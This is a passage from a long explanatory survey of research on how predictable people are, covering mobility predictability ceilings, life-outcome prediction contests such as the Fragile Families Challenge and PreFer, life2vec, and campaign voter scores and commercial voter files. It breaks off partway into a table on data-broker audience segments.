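Later models remain below most of these ceilings, and complex ones often predict little better than simple ones. *A refined maximum predictability for next location prediction with fusion knowledge* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares a Markov model with four neural networks, using GPS records from Beijing and check-ins, the visits that people choose to post, from the social network Foursquare. It also calculates ceilings with a method that accounts for the time of day. The table compares its results with those for the Danish students.

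| Study | Task | Ceiling | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ikanovic and Mollgaard | Area in the next hour, Denmark | 95.5% | 88.3% |
| Ikanovic and Mollgaard | Next place, Denmark | 71% | 40% |
| Cuttone and colleagues | Next place, Denmark | 68% | under 45% |
| Huang and colleagues | Next place, Beijing | 67% | 56% |
| Huang and colleagues | Next check-in, Porto Alegre | 43% | 27% |
| Huang and colleagues | Next check-in, New York | 41% | 25% |
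| Huang and colleagues | Next check-in, Tokyo | 28% | 21% |

In Beijing, the Markov model was right 53.5% of the time and the best neural network 55.7%. Scores for check-ins are low partly because people post only some of their visits.

Large language models have not made people's next destinations easy to predict. In *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?*, Wang, Carroll and colleagues (2026) gave one of OpenAI's GPT-5 models the movements of 1,000 Shenzhen residents up to 2 p.m. on a Monday and asked it to pick each person's next destination from a list of 100. The model was right 5.6% of the time without records from earlier days and 18.5% of the time with six days of them. A simple rule based on how often and how recently the person had visited each place was right 33% of the time. For destinations that did not appear in the records, the model was right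 0.4% of the time, worse than picking at random.

These scores depend heavily on how the researchers built the lists. The 99 wrong answers were the places nearest to the person, so the true destination was often the farthest on the list. A rule that always chose the farthest place would have beaten every model. When Wang and colleagues used popular places as the wrong answers instead, the language model's accuracy on a subset of 300 people rose from 22% to 64%, compared with 44% for the simple rule.

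Their test of demographics is more informative because they compared the same people and lists with and without demographic details. Adding age, gender, occupation and income made no detectable difference to accuracy. The model did use these details, since giving it another person's lowered its accuracy by 5.4 percentage points. A few days of past movements were far more useful than a demographic profile for predicting where someone would go next.

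### Errors in the ceiling itself

A ceiling on predictability is supposed to show whether better algorithms are worth the effort. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) reason in *Predictability of Complex Systems* that the further the best existing model falls below the ceiling, the more room there is for improvement. This works only if the ceiling is accurate, and the standard estimate can be too high or too low.

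An estimated ceiling on predictability is too low if models can exceed it. Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues (2019), in *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility*, tested seven methods on three sets of movement records and found that recurrent neural networks, which retain information from earlier in a sequence, exceeded the ceiling. They also cite a study of 500,000 phone users in which a Markov model was right 91% of the time, although the estimated ceiling was 88%. They argue that the standard method of estimating the ceiling misses connections between visits that are far apart in time. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) reports that Lempel-Ziv estimates of entropy approach the true value slowly and are usually too high for short records, which also makes the ceiling too low.

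The standard method can also miss patterns that depend on the time of day. Huang and colleagues give the example of a person who is always at the depot at one time of day, and at another time of day is always at a different address. An algorithm that used the time of day could predict at least half of these locations correctly, but the standard calculation gives an upper limit of 37%.

On the other hand, Fano's inequality can give a ceiling far above the accuracy any algorithm could achieve. A person with 50 places on record might nearly always toss a coin to choose between two of them. Her entropy would be about 1 bit and the formula would give a ceiling of about 90%, but no algorithm could be right much more than half the time. The ceiling is attainable only if one place is very likely and the remaining probability is spread evenly over the others. A ceiling of 93% therefore does not show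 that some algorithm could be right 93% of the time.

This looseness seems to matter in practice. In *BER-PEF* (2026), Xu, Ding and colleagues compared the standard ceiling with the accuracy of the best of three models on Foursquare check-ins, including partly scrambled versions of the data, and found that the ceiling was about 44 percentage points higher on average. They also tried other estimates, some based on how often similar recent movements led to different next places, and the closest came within about one point of the best model. But matching the best of three models doesn't prove that no other model could do better. As the researchers acknowledge, nobody can observe the true ceiling in real data, and it changes with the information available. For example, adding the time and the type of place raised a model's accuracy on the New York check-ins from 36% to about 40%.

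### What contacts reveal about a person's writing

*Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell, 2017) applied the same mathematics to writing, with words in place of locations. It used about 31 million public posts from 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts each mentioned most. The average entropy of a user's text was 6.6 bits per word, equivalent to choosing at random among about 97 words. For a typical vocabulary of 5,000 words, this limits the accuracy of predicting the next word from the user's own earlier posts to 53%.

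The researchers then replaced the user's earlier posts with those of the contacts and measured how long a run of the user's words had already appeared in a contact's posts. The posts of eight or nine contacts together gave as high a ceiling on predictability as the user's own posts. Contacts who often mentioned the user were more informative, while those who posted very frequently or had many connections were less so.

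Bagrow and colleagues fitted a curve to these results and estimated that accuracy could reach at most about 61% using an unlimited number of contacts, compared with 64% using the contacts and the user together. The ratio of these figures gives their main result, that contacts alone provide 95% of the achievable accuracy. They conclude that a platform could in principle use friends' posts to profile people who have deleted their accounts or never joined.

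The 95% figure exaggerates how much friends reveal. When the researchers replaced the real contacts with other users' contacts, or with random posts from the same hours, the ceiling still reached 51.2%, which is 80% of the full 64%. Most of the predictability comes from common patterns of English and from news that everyone is discussing. Real contacts add about 10 percentage points, a genuine social signal, but only for predicting the next word, which is often "the" or "of". The study did not test whether contacts' posts reveal a person's party, health or plans.

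Bagrow and colleagues' results imply that deleting an account removes less information than it seems to, because the company may still know who the person's friends were and can read what they write. But the study looked at people who were still active, whose friends were replying to them and discussing the same things. The researchers point out that information from friends can become outdated, because friends change and may write differently once the person has gone. If someone never joined, the company would first need to learn from another source who their friends are.

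### Rare decisions and changes of routine

Entropy ceilings average over every step in a sequence, so they mostly reflect ordinary hours. Three months contain about 2,200 hours, and an algorithm that was right 93% of the time would be wrong for about 150 of them. A person could vote, attend a job interview and join two demonstrations in those 150 hours, so the algorithm could miss all of these events and still reach the ceiling. The ceiling also applies only to predicting the next step, which Kulkarni and colleagues distinguish from how far ahead anyone can predict.

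The calculation also assumes that a person's habits are stable, because Lempel-Ziv estimates approach the true entropy only if the statistical patterns in the sequence stay the same over time. One student in Cuttone and colleagues' data moved to a new home in the twentieth week, and the student's weekly routine changed. A model trained on the first nineteen weeks would have kept predicting returns to the old home until it had enough data on the new one.

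People's movements can be fairly regular even after a disaster. Cuttone and colleagues cite a study of Haiti after the 2010 earthquake that found a predictability ceiling of 85%. That figure describes movement after the earthquake, so nobody could have used it beforehand to foresee when the old routines would end. Xu, Bi and colleagues note that large changes in predictability often accompany major changes in a system or its surroundings. A sudden fall in predictability may therefore help to detect an upheaval that has begun, which is easier than forecasting one.

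Births and job losses happen too rarely in one person's life for researchers to measure the entropy of their sequence. Researchers instead have to compare many people and estimate the irreducible error, which is the error left when people with identical recorded data have different outcomes. They have done this for births by simulation.

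## Contests to predict later life events

The best evidence on how well anyone can predict events such as births and job losses comes from contests that use the common task method. An organiser gives many teams the same data and asks them to predict the same outcomes. The teams may use any technique, and the organiser scores every entry the same way on held-out cases, whose outcomes the teams have never seen. If every team scores badly, one team's mistakes can't easily explain the result.

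### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known contest of this kind is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It drew on a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers had collected data on the families at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9. They had questioned mothers, fathers, teachers and eventually the children, and had visited homes to give vocabulary tests and observe the neighbourhood. The contest dataset contained 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families.

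By 2017 the researchers also had data from age 15 that they had not yet released, so they could ask teams to predict outcomes the teams had not seen. They chose six. Three were measured on a scale: the child's grade point average (GPA), the child's grit, and the household's material hardship, which covers problems such as hunger and unpaid bills. The other three were yes-or-no events: whether the family was evicted, whether the child's main caregiver was laid off, and whether the caregiver took part in job training. Teams received the outcomes for half of the families and had five months to predict the rest.

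None of the 160 teams that submitted valid entries predicted any outcome accurately. Salganik and colleagues report that the best held-out R² was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for GPA, 0.06 for grit, and about 0.05 or less for the three events. An R² of 0.19 means that the best team's typical error (root mean squared error) was only 10% smaller than if it had guessed the average GPA for every child.

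The organisers also built a benchmark model with four variables that an expert had picked. Three described the mother at the child's birth: her race or ethnicity, her marital status and her education. The fourth was the outcome itself at age 9, or something close to it. This model did only slightly worse than the best entries and beat many of the others. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (Domingue, Rahal and colleagues, 2025) compares the benchmark with the best entry for the yes-or-no events. R² rose from 0.014 to 0.044 for eviction, from 0.009 to 0.028 for layoffs and from 0.049 to 0.050 for job training.

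The entries also made similar predictions. For every outcome, even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth, and combining the entries did not substantially improve accuracy. The teams tended to be wrong about the same families. They missed children with unusually high or low grades and families that experienced an eviction or a layoff, which are the families a social service would most want to find.

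Sara McLanahan, one of the project's researchers, gave Princeton SPIA (2020), the university's school of public affairs, two possible explanations. Either luck matters a great deal in people's lives, or social scientists' theories leave out some important variables. She thought it too early to say which.

### Irreducible error and learning error

Lundberg and colleagues tried to find out by separating two sources of error. They call people "observationally identical" if all their recorded data are the same. The best possible prediction for such a group, judged by squared error, is the group's average outcome. A prediction can therefore go wrong because the person differs from the group's average, or because the model has estimated that average badly:

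E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

Y is the outcome, X is the recorded data and f(X) is the model's prediction. The first term on the right, the spread of outcomes within each group, is the irreducible error. The second is learning error, the squared distance between the model's prediction and the group's true average. Suppose that half of the children with a certain record have a GPA of 2.0 and half have 3.0. The best prediction is 2.5, which leaves an irreducible error of 0.25. A model that predicts 2.7 adds a learning error of 0.2², or 0.04, for a total of 0.29. No algorithm can get below 0.25 without more information about the children.

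To see where the irreducible error came from, the researchers interviewed 40 of the families. They chose many whose child's GPA was far above or below what the Challenge's best model had predicted. The person leading each interview did not know the child's grades or the prediction, and so was less tempted to look for a story that fitted them.

Charles had a GPA of 1.75, although the model had predicted 3.15. He attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could watch him. During the term the survey covered, he had moved to the basement and often played video games. His mother then ended the arrangement, and his grades recovered. Data from his first nine years could not have included these events because they happened later.

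Hennessey's GPA was 1.25, but the model had predicted 2.71. When asked at age 9 how close she felt to her mother, she had chosen "not very close", the lowest of four options. In the interview she described physical fights, and times when her mother threw her out of the house or called the police. The model could not distinguish her from other children who had chosen the same answer. In other cases the survey did not cover something important, such as the help of an elderly neighbour who got a girl called Lola ready for school each morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities.

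These histories are plausible, but they cannot show how much of the error each cause explains. People can usually explain bad grades afterwards, and other children may have played video games in the basement and done well. The interviews are more informative about what was missing. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, because the important facts differed from one family to the next.

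The decomposition also shows that the effect of more data depends on whether it adds people or variables. Adding people reduces learning error but leaves irreducible error unchanged. Adding variables can reduce irreducible error, but it gives the model more to learn from the same number of people. Even if an expert cut the variables to 1,000 and allowed only their separate effects and pairwise interactions, a model would have to estimate 500,500 weights from the Challenge's 2,121 training families.

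Lundberg and colleagues expect predictions of life outcomes from surveys to usually have low accuracy. They make exceptions for outcomes that change slowly, so that past values are a good guide to future ones, and for predictions over a very short time, such as a day.

### 484 outcomes for the same families

Six outcomes are too few to show how predictable life outcomes usually are. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used data from the same families up to age 9 to predict 484 outcomes at age 15. Instead of competing teams, they used an automated procedure that trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. It chose the best model on one set of families and scored it on another, because a model picked from thousands ranks first partly by luck. On the five outcomes that both projects covered, the procedure's scores were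 close to those of the Challenge's winners.

The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average for everyone. The table shows some of the most predictable outcomes, along with the R² of a one-variable benchmark.

| Outcome at age 15 | Chosen model | One variable |
|---|---:|---:|
| Caregiver married to the child's other parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
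| Height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Skin colour, as judged by the interviewer | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Caregiver has ever smoked regularly | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Doctor has diagnosed asthma | 0.46 | 0.45 |

Most of these are lasting conditions. A caregiver who had smoked by the time the child was 9 would still be recorded as having "ever smoked" six years later, so part of this success is closer to inferring a trait than to predicting an event.

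Skill, the gain over the one-variable benchmark, had a median of 0.01. For the most predictable tenth of outcomes, median R² was 0.35 but median skill was only 0.06. Skill was higher for height, at 0.29, but the benchmark used only the child's sex. When the researchers added the child's height percentile at age 9, this two-variable model also reached an R² of 0.62.

The median of 0.03 depends on what the survey asked. The outcomes include how many school days a week the child ate breakfast and whether the home was dark inside, which few people would call life outcomes. Single answers like these are also noisy. Scales that combine several answers were more predictable, but their median R² was still only 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the other outcomes. The median was 0.11 for outcomes about parents alone and 0.02 for those about the child alone, possibly because adults' lives are more settled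 than teenagers'.

The procedure had limits too. Each model used at most 50 variables, and a specialist working on one outcome might have prepared the data better. Cantrell and colleagues also left out newer methods, such as models already trained on many other tables of data. The sample was small, so the results could not show what the same methods would achieve with data on millions of people.

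### Predicting births in the Netherlands

In a Dutch contest called PreFer, 147 researchers in 41 teams used data up to the end of 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) report the contest in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*.

The organisers offered two sources of data. One was a survey panel whose members had answered questions for years about their work, health, values, relationships and plans for children. Outcomes were known for only 1,382 of them, with 987 used for training and 395 for testing. The other was the government's registers, which cover the entire population and contain data on income, jobs, education, benefits, housing and family ties, with most records going back to about 1995. A smaller group of 12 teams used the registers,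 with about 4 million people for training.

The table gives F1 scores. The ceiling comes from a simulation of the chance involved in conception and pregnancy.

| Model | Survey | Registers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Basic demographics | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Stated intentions only | 0.64 | – |
| Best entry | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Simulated ceiling | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.88 to 0.96 |

In the registers, 15% of people had a child. The best model identified 64% of them, and 55% of the people it flagged had a child. Of every 1,000 people, it would therefore flag about 175, including 96 of the 150 who had a child. The best survey model identified a similar share, 66%, but 91% of the people it flagged had a child.

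Both winners used gradient boosting, as the German browsing study had. A version of life2vec, a model that treats a life as a sequence of events, scored 0.57 on the register data, and so did a large language model trained on written versions of people's records. These entries date from 2024, and newer models may do better.

The best entries scored three times as high as the demographic baseline, but the baseline was weak. Predicting a child for everyone would give an F1 score of 0.36 in the survey and 0.26 in the registers, both higher than the baseline's. The baseline scored low partly because it flagged only people whose estimated probability of having a child was above 50%, while the teams could choose a cut-off that suited the F1 score.

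The survey model's lead over the register model is also smaller than it looks, because 22% of the people in the survey sample had a child, compared with 15% in the registers, and F1 tends to rise with the base rate. When the organisers adjusted the survey data to match the registers' rate, the survey model's score fell to 0.63. A fairer comparison used the people in the survey's test set who could be linked to the registers. The register model, trained on 4 million people, had a larger squared error for them than the survey model, which was trained on about a thousand.

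Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people whether and when they intended to have a child. A model that used just those answers scored 0.64, and only 38% of the survey entries beat it. When the organisers removed the questions about intentions from two of the strongest models, both did much worse. People often know things about their own plans that are hard to infer from their circumstances. Similarly, party identification predicted American votes better than a long list of demographics did.

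Training on more people helped surprisingly little. The register model improved only marginally beyond about 100,000 training cases, a small fraction of those available, and the survey model beyond about 1,000. Better algorithms may not help much either, since the five best register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child. Adding a different kind of information helped more. When the organisers added the register model's predictions to the survey model as an extra variable, its F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.68 among people with both survey and register data.

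### How much chance in conception explains

Two couples with identical records may try for a baby, and one may conceive in the first month and the other in the fourth year. Sivak and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much this kind of chance limits prediction.

The researchers began with the ages, partnerships and intentions of 1,231 women in the survey and drew a large artificial population from them. In the simulation, everyone who had a partner and wanted a child within three years began trying immediately. The program then randomly generated when each person conceived and whether the pregnancy led to a live birth, using age-specific probabilities from medical research. It also added some births among people who had a partner but did not want a child, to represent failed contraception. The researchers then trained a model on everyone's age, partnership and intentions, which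 were the only things besides chance that affected the simulated births. Any errors it made on held-out cases were therefore due to chance.

For the survey data, this model reached an F1 of 0.94 if failed contraception caused 1% of births, and 0.86 if it caused 17%, the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned. The best real model scored 0.76, which is 0.24 short of a perfect score, while the simulated one fell short by 0.06 to 0.14. As a rough guide, chance in reproduction could therefore account for between a quarter and just over half of the survey model's shortfall, and about a tenth to three tenths of the register model's.

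Like the entropy ceilings for movement, this ceiling depends on its assumptions. It may be too high, because the simulated people never changed their minds, separated or put off trying to conceive. Real people do, and some of their reasons are as unpredictable as conception. It could also be too low, because genetic or medical data might reveal which couples will take longer to conceive, making some of what the simulation treats as chance predictable. Sivak and colleagues think most of it will remain unpredictable in practice, because a forecaster would need data on individual menstrual cycles and cells.

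### More successful predictions

Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, they present the original life2vec and argue that accurate predictions about individuals are possible with sufficiently detailed data. They used Danish registers covering about 6 million people from 2008 to 2015. They turned each record, such as a salary payment, a house move or a diagnosis, into a short "sentence" in an artificial language, and arranged each person's sentences by date. They first trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to fill in hidden parts of these sequences and to recognise whether events were in the right order, and then trained it to make particular predictions.

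Life2vec's main task was to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would survive the four years after 1 January 2016. It scored 0.41 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the agreement between yes-or-no predictions and outcomes and is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The researchers corrected the score for people who had emigrated or disappeared from the records. Life2vec did 11% better than the baselines, which were actuarial life tables, logistic regression and two older kinds of neural network. If the 11% is a relative gain, the best baseline scored about 0.37.

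This is a real improvement, but it contradicts the Challenge less than the wording suggests. The coefficient is a correlation, and squaring 0.41 gives about 0.17, close to the R² of 0.19 for GPA. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one is based on yes-or-no labels and the other on predicted values. Death is also a favourable outcome to predict from this data, because the records included diagnoses. The model did better for people with more health events, so it was probably often detecting an illness that had already begun. PreFer's organisers had withheld medical treatments, prescriptions and health costs as too sensitive. A team adapted life2vec to predict Dutch births, but gradient boosting did slightly better.

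Savcisens and colleagues also predicted people's answers to four questionnaire items about extraversion. Life2vec did better than a recurrent neural network on all four, but the difference was statistically significant on only two. They concluded that much of the model's versatility came from the data.

Few researchers have records on 6 million people, and *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) used a German panel study of only about 65,000. It started from a language model that had already learned from ordinary text how education, jobs and illnesses are related. The researchers wrote each life as a list of events, cut the list off at a random point, and had the model predict the next event and the age at which it would happen.

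| Model | Right event | Right event and age |
|---|---:|---:|
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% |
| Gradient boosting | 58.2% | 15.0% |
| Logistic regression | 52.9% | 8.6% |

According to the abstract, LifeSentence achieved a threefold improvement over the best baselines in predicting both an event and the age at which it happened. But the improvement over gradient boosting, the strongest baseline, was 2.4-fold. It came almost entirely from better predictions of timing, since LifeSentence was only 3.4 percentage points better at predicting the event.

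Predicting the next event is also easier in some ways than predicting a birth within three years. There is always a next event, and many events follow almost automatically from the one before. The end of military service, for example, nearly always follows its start. Death was harder to predict. When it was the next event, LifeSentence predicted it 29.8% of the time, nearly three times the best baseline's rate. When the model was given a future event and had to predict only its timing, it was wrong by 4.2 years on average.

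The strongest evidence against general pessimism about prediction comes from much older data. In *Large language models predict cognition and education*, Wolfram (2025) studied British people born in one week of 1958. At age 11 they had written essays, typically about 250 words long, imagining their lives at 25, and their teachers had rated their abilities and behaviour. Many later gave blood samples for genetic analysis. Wolfram used a language model to convert the essays into numbers and combined these with the teachers' ratings and the genetic data.

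The combined model inferred cognitive ability with an R² of 0.7, close to the agreement between two sittings of the same test. It also predicted the education that people had completed by age 33 with an R² of 0.38, twice the Challenge's score for GPA, even though it predicted 22 years ahead rather than six. When Wolfram built a survey model similar to the Challenge's benchmark, it did about as badly as the original, so better information about the children seems to explain much of the difference. Final education may also be easier to predict than GPA, because it reflects many years of schooling and is less affected by one bad term.

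These results are hard to rank because the studies used different outcomes, horizons and comparisons.

| Study | Outcome | Horizon | Best result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salganik and colleagues | GPA at 15 | 6 years | R² 0.19 | Four variables: slightly lower |
| Cantrell and colleagues | 484 outcomes at 15 | 6 years | Median R² 0.03 | One variable: median gain 0.01 |
| Sivak and colleagues | New child, survey | Within 3 years | F1 0.76 | Intentions: 0.64 |
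| Savcisens and colleagues | Death, ages 30 to 55 | Within 4 years | Correlation 0.41 | Older models: 11% gain |
| Liu and colleagues | Type of next event | Varies | 61.6% correct | Gradient boosting: 58.2% |
| Wolfram | Education by 33 | 22 years | R² 0.38 | Survey model: near the Challenge's level |

A short prediction horizon helps when the event has already begun to develop, as with a fatal illness. Predicting further ahead is less of a problem when the outcome depends on something stable, such as ability at school. Events that depend on later shocks or on decisions people haven't yet made are the hardest to predict. How impressive a result looks also depends on what it is compared with, and life2vec's advantage would seem much larger if the only alternative had been to guess.

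### From surveys and registers to digital traces

None of these studies used digital traces. They used surveys, which contain what researchers thought to ask, and registers, which contain what governments need for taxes, benefits and schools. Companies often hold traces of far more people. Cantrell and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to such data, and Lundberg and colleagues point out that traces may be less useful for prediction than survey answers, despite their quantity.

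Later events must also cause errors in predictions made from traces. A complete log of Charles's first nine years would not have shown that he would later do his schoolwork in the basement. Traces might do better than a survey where the survey measured something crudely. If a company had been able to read Hennessey's messages to her mother, it would probably have learned more from them than from a box marked "not very close".

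They might also reveal intentions that the Dutch registers do not contain, as when someone searches for advice on conceiving. The contests did not test whether such signals are as informative as asking people directly. Many would also come late, like the purchases from which the American retailer inferred pregnancies.

PreFer's flat learning curves suggest that a company gains little on this kind of task by adding more people with the same sort of records. But with richer data the curves might flatten only at larger sample sizes, because a model with more variables has more to learn. Unlike contest entrants, companies can also update their predictions every day and often need to predict only a week ahead. Cantrell and colleagues expect accuracy to fall as the horizon lengthens, but say researchers have not yet established how fast.

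In another respect, the contests were easier than commercial forecasting, because the teams trained their models on people whose outcomes came from the same years as the test outcomes. The models could therefore learn how the pandemic or a recession had affected everyone. A company that wants to predict next year's births or layoffs can train only on earlier years, and the patterns may have changed since then.

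## What campaigns and data brokers know about voters

American election campaigns have an advantage over the teams that tried to predict births and layoffs, because elections recur every two years and officials keep a public record of who voted. The record shows whether a person voted, but not for whom. Campaigns combine it with other data to estimate how each registered voter will behave. They can also buy data from brokers, companies that collect or infer facts about people and sell them to advertisers.

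### How a voter gets a score from 0 to 100

Campaigns start from the voter file, the official list of registered voters in each state. *Political Campaigns and Big Data* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2014) describes how campaigns use it. Both authors had first-hand experience, since Nickerson had run experiments for Barack Obama's 2012 campaign and Rogers had co-founded an institute that advises progressive groups. The file gives a voter's address, phone number, date of birth, usually gender, and which elections they voted in. In some states it also shows the party they registered with. Campaigns then add census figures for the neighbourhood, such as average income, and past election results for the precinct, the small area that votes at one polling place.

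To estimate whom people support, a campaign first needs known answers. It phones a sample of voters and asks them. Analysts then fit a model that links the answers to the facts on file, and apply it to everyone the campaign did not call. In 2014 most campaigns used ordinary regression, and for yes-or-no outcomes they used logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Here p is the probability that a voter supports the candidate, the x's are facts about the voter and the b's are weights learned from the phone survey. The score is 100 times p. Suppose a is −0.2 and the model adds 2.0 for a registered Democrat, 0.4 for someone under 30 and 0.3 for a precinct slightly more Democratic than average. A 26-year-old registered Democrat in such a precinct has a total of 2.5, which gives a score of 92. If the state did not record her party, the total would be 0.5 and the score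 62.

A turnout score works the same way, but needs no phone calls because the file already shows who voted last time.

A support score of 70 means that about 70 of every 100 people with that score would support the candidate. It doesn't measure how strongly anyone feels. Nickerson and Rogers point out that people who score 50 may have firm opinions that the campaign can't guess. Scores can also be right on average but useless for choosing whom to contact. This would happen if a campaign gave every voter in a 52% Democratic state a 52% chance of being a Democrat. Useful scores spread people out towards 0 and 100 while remaining correct for each group of people with the same score.

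Campaigns are better at identifying their own supporters than their opponents' supporters. They know who has donated to them, volunteered or joined their email list, but they can't see who has done so for the other side. As a result, when campaigns score voters from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to support the candidate, typically two to three times as many voters score 99 or 100 as score 0 or 1.

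Campaigns also calculate a third kind of score, which predicts how a voter will respond to being contacted. This score estimates uplift, so it requires a randomised experiment. Nickerson and Rogers say these responses are difficult to predict.

Even a mediocre score can be useful to a campaign. In one of their examples, a phone bank charges $4 for each completed fundraising call. Of every 100 people called, 60 give nothing, 20 give $10, 10 give $20 and 10 give $60, so the campaign raises $1,000 and pays $400. If a score lets the campaign skip half of the people who would give nothing, it still raises $1,000 but pays only $280. Its profit rises by 20%, from $600 to $720, even though three in seven of the remaining calls raise no money.

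### Why vote history and party registration matter most

Campaigns used to judge how likely people were to vote by counting how many of the last four general elections they had voted in. Someone who had voted in three was a "3 of 4 voter". Voter files now often cover more than 50 elections, including primaries and local contests. According to Nickerson and Rogers, using the whole history explains about one-third more of the variation in turnout than the old rule. If the old rule explained 30% of the variation, the full history would explain about 40%. Adding other variables can improve the prediction further, but rarely by as much.

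Consumer data adds very little to these models. Income and education predict turnout on their own, but Nickerson and Rogers report that they no longer do once the model includes past voting. An educated person's habit of voting already shows up in their voting record. Details such as magazine subscriptions and car purchases are expensive and available for few people, so campaigns mostly avoid them. The most important data campaigns buy is up-to-date phone numbers, because those in the official file can be 20 years old.

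In *Hacking the Electorate* (2015), the political scientist Eitan Hersh similarly argues that campaigns learn about voters mainly from public records, because commercial records have limited power to predict political traits. He studied data used between 2008 and 2014, much of it from Democratic organisations, including the 2012 Obama campaign.

Hersh (2018), in *Written Testimony of Eitan Hersh*, gave a US Senate committee boat ownership as an example of information that is correlated with party but adds almost nothing to a campaign's predictions. Boat owners are more likely than other people to be Republicans. But a campaign that knows a voter is a 55-year-old white man in a rich, Republican-leaning seaside town already expects him to be a Republican, so learning that he owns a boat hardly changes its estimate.

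Party registration is much more informative, but campaigns can't get it everywhere. Some states let voters register as members of a party. Others record which party's primary a person voted in, which campaigns can use instead. Hersh's chapter *The Perceived Partisan* (2015) counts seventeen states where both kinds of record were available in 2010. He argues that campaigns in such states can predict how a person will vote with high accuracy from public records alone. However, Nickerson and Rogers note that registration does not predict the candidate preferences of older voters in many Southern states, where people had registered as Democrats when nearly everyone did.

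The available records also affect whom campaigns talk to. Obama's campaigns wanted to mobilise young people, and voter files in nearly every state include age, so volunteers could look for a 20-year-old woman in rural Ohio. Hersh suggests that without her date of birth, they might have canvassed college towns and missed her. People with more education and people who favoured gay rights were also more likely to support Obama, but the campaign had no list of either group and no data that predicted well who belonged to them.

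Campaigns make many mistakes when they have to infer a trait. In the targeting models Hersh studied, predictions that a voter was black or Hispanic were wrong about 25% to 30% of the time. He expects models of personality or opinions on particular issues to do much worse, because they lack clues as strong as names and neighbourhoods are for race. However, the Pew Research Center (2018) found that commercial voter files generally measure race and ethnicity well. The two findings are compatible because some states record race at registration, so vendors need to guess it only in the others.

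### Pew's test of commercial voter files

Companies also sell national voter files, which combine the states' records with consumer data and the companies' own scores. Pew tested five of these files using a survey panel whose members had answered questions about their politics. It gave the vendors the panellists' details and asked them to find each person. Of the 3,985 panellists who had taken part in a survey in late 2016 and given a name, 91% were found by at least one vendor.

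The vendors also estimated each person's party, and Pew compared these estimates with the panellists' own answers. The table shows the share of panellists classified correctly in the two best files and the worst.

| File | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| File 1 | 76% | 85% | 70% |
| File 2 | 73% | 81% | 69% |
| File 4 | 59% | 68% | 55% |

Democrats were easier to identify in all the files. Pew attributes this partly to the large majority of black Americans who are Democrats or lean Democratic. File 4 did badly partly because it classified 20% of its matched panellists as independents, while only 3% of them said they leaned towards neither party.

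The best results are close to the 77% that the Facebook Likes study implies for telling Democrats from Republicans, but the vendors also had to classify people with weak party loyalties. They had registration records for only some states, so accuracy was probably well above 76% in those states and below it in the rest. A campaign that used File 1 to choose whom to remind to vote would still contact many of its opponents' supporters.

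The records of past voting were more reliable than the party estimates, though they had gaps. Only 42% of the panellists appeared in all five files. For 85% of that group, all five files had the same record of whether the person had voted in 2016. People's voting histories get lost when they move or change their names. In the files, turnout among panellists was 3 to 9 points lower in 2012 than in 2016, although national turnout was almost the same in both years.

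Records were also a better measure of turnout than asking people. In the survey, 77% of citizens said they had voted in 2016, but Pew found a record of a vote for only 65% after searching all five files. Actual turnout was about 60%. About 12% of eligible adults had said they voted but had no record of it in any file. Asking works better for party, because no official record shows how people feel about a party, and few people have a reason to lie about it.

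The vendors' scores for how likely people were to vote varied in accuracy. Pew divided the people each vendor matched into four equal groups by score. In File 1, the lowest group had an average score of 51, and 47% voted. In File 4, the lowest group had an average score of 27, but 68% voted. A campaign using File 4 to find people who needed a reminder would have wasted much of its effort on people who were going to vote anyway. The panel may have made the scores look worse than they were, because people who answer political surveys vote more than others with similar records. Pew suggests that answering the surveys may itself encourage them to vote.

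Even so, the scores improved the estimate for the whole electorate. Panellists who said they had voted preferred Hillary Clinton to Donald Trump by 7 points, while her actual lead in the national vote was 2 points. When Pew weighted people's answers by their turnout scores, her lead fell to 3 or 4 points with every file that included such scores, including File 4. Scores that were far too low for many individuals still helped, because they gave less weight to the kinds of people who tend not to vote.

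### How accurate brokers' audience segments are

Outside politics, advertisers rarely have anything as reliable as the voter file. They often use cookies, small files that websites place in a browser and that let a broker follow it from site to site. If a browser visits make-up sites, the broker may label its user female. Brokers sell these labels as "segments", such as men aged 25 to 34 or people interested in travel. *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) tested more than 90 segments from 19 brokers, using Australian data. It put American spending on such data and targeting services at $19.2 billion.

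In the central test, the researchers linked brokers' cookies to members of a survey panel whose age, sex and interests they knew. The table compares the share of people in a segment who fitted its label, averaged across brokers, with the share expected among internet users picked at random.

| Segment | Fitted the label | Random choice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Men | 42.3% | 50% |
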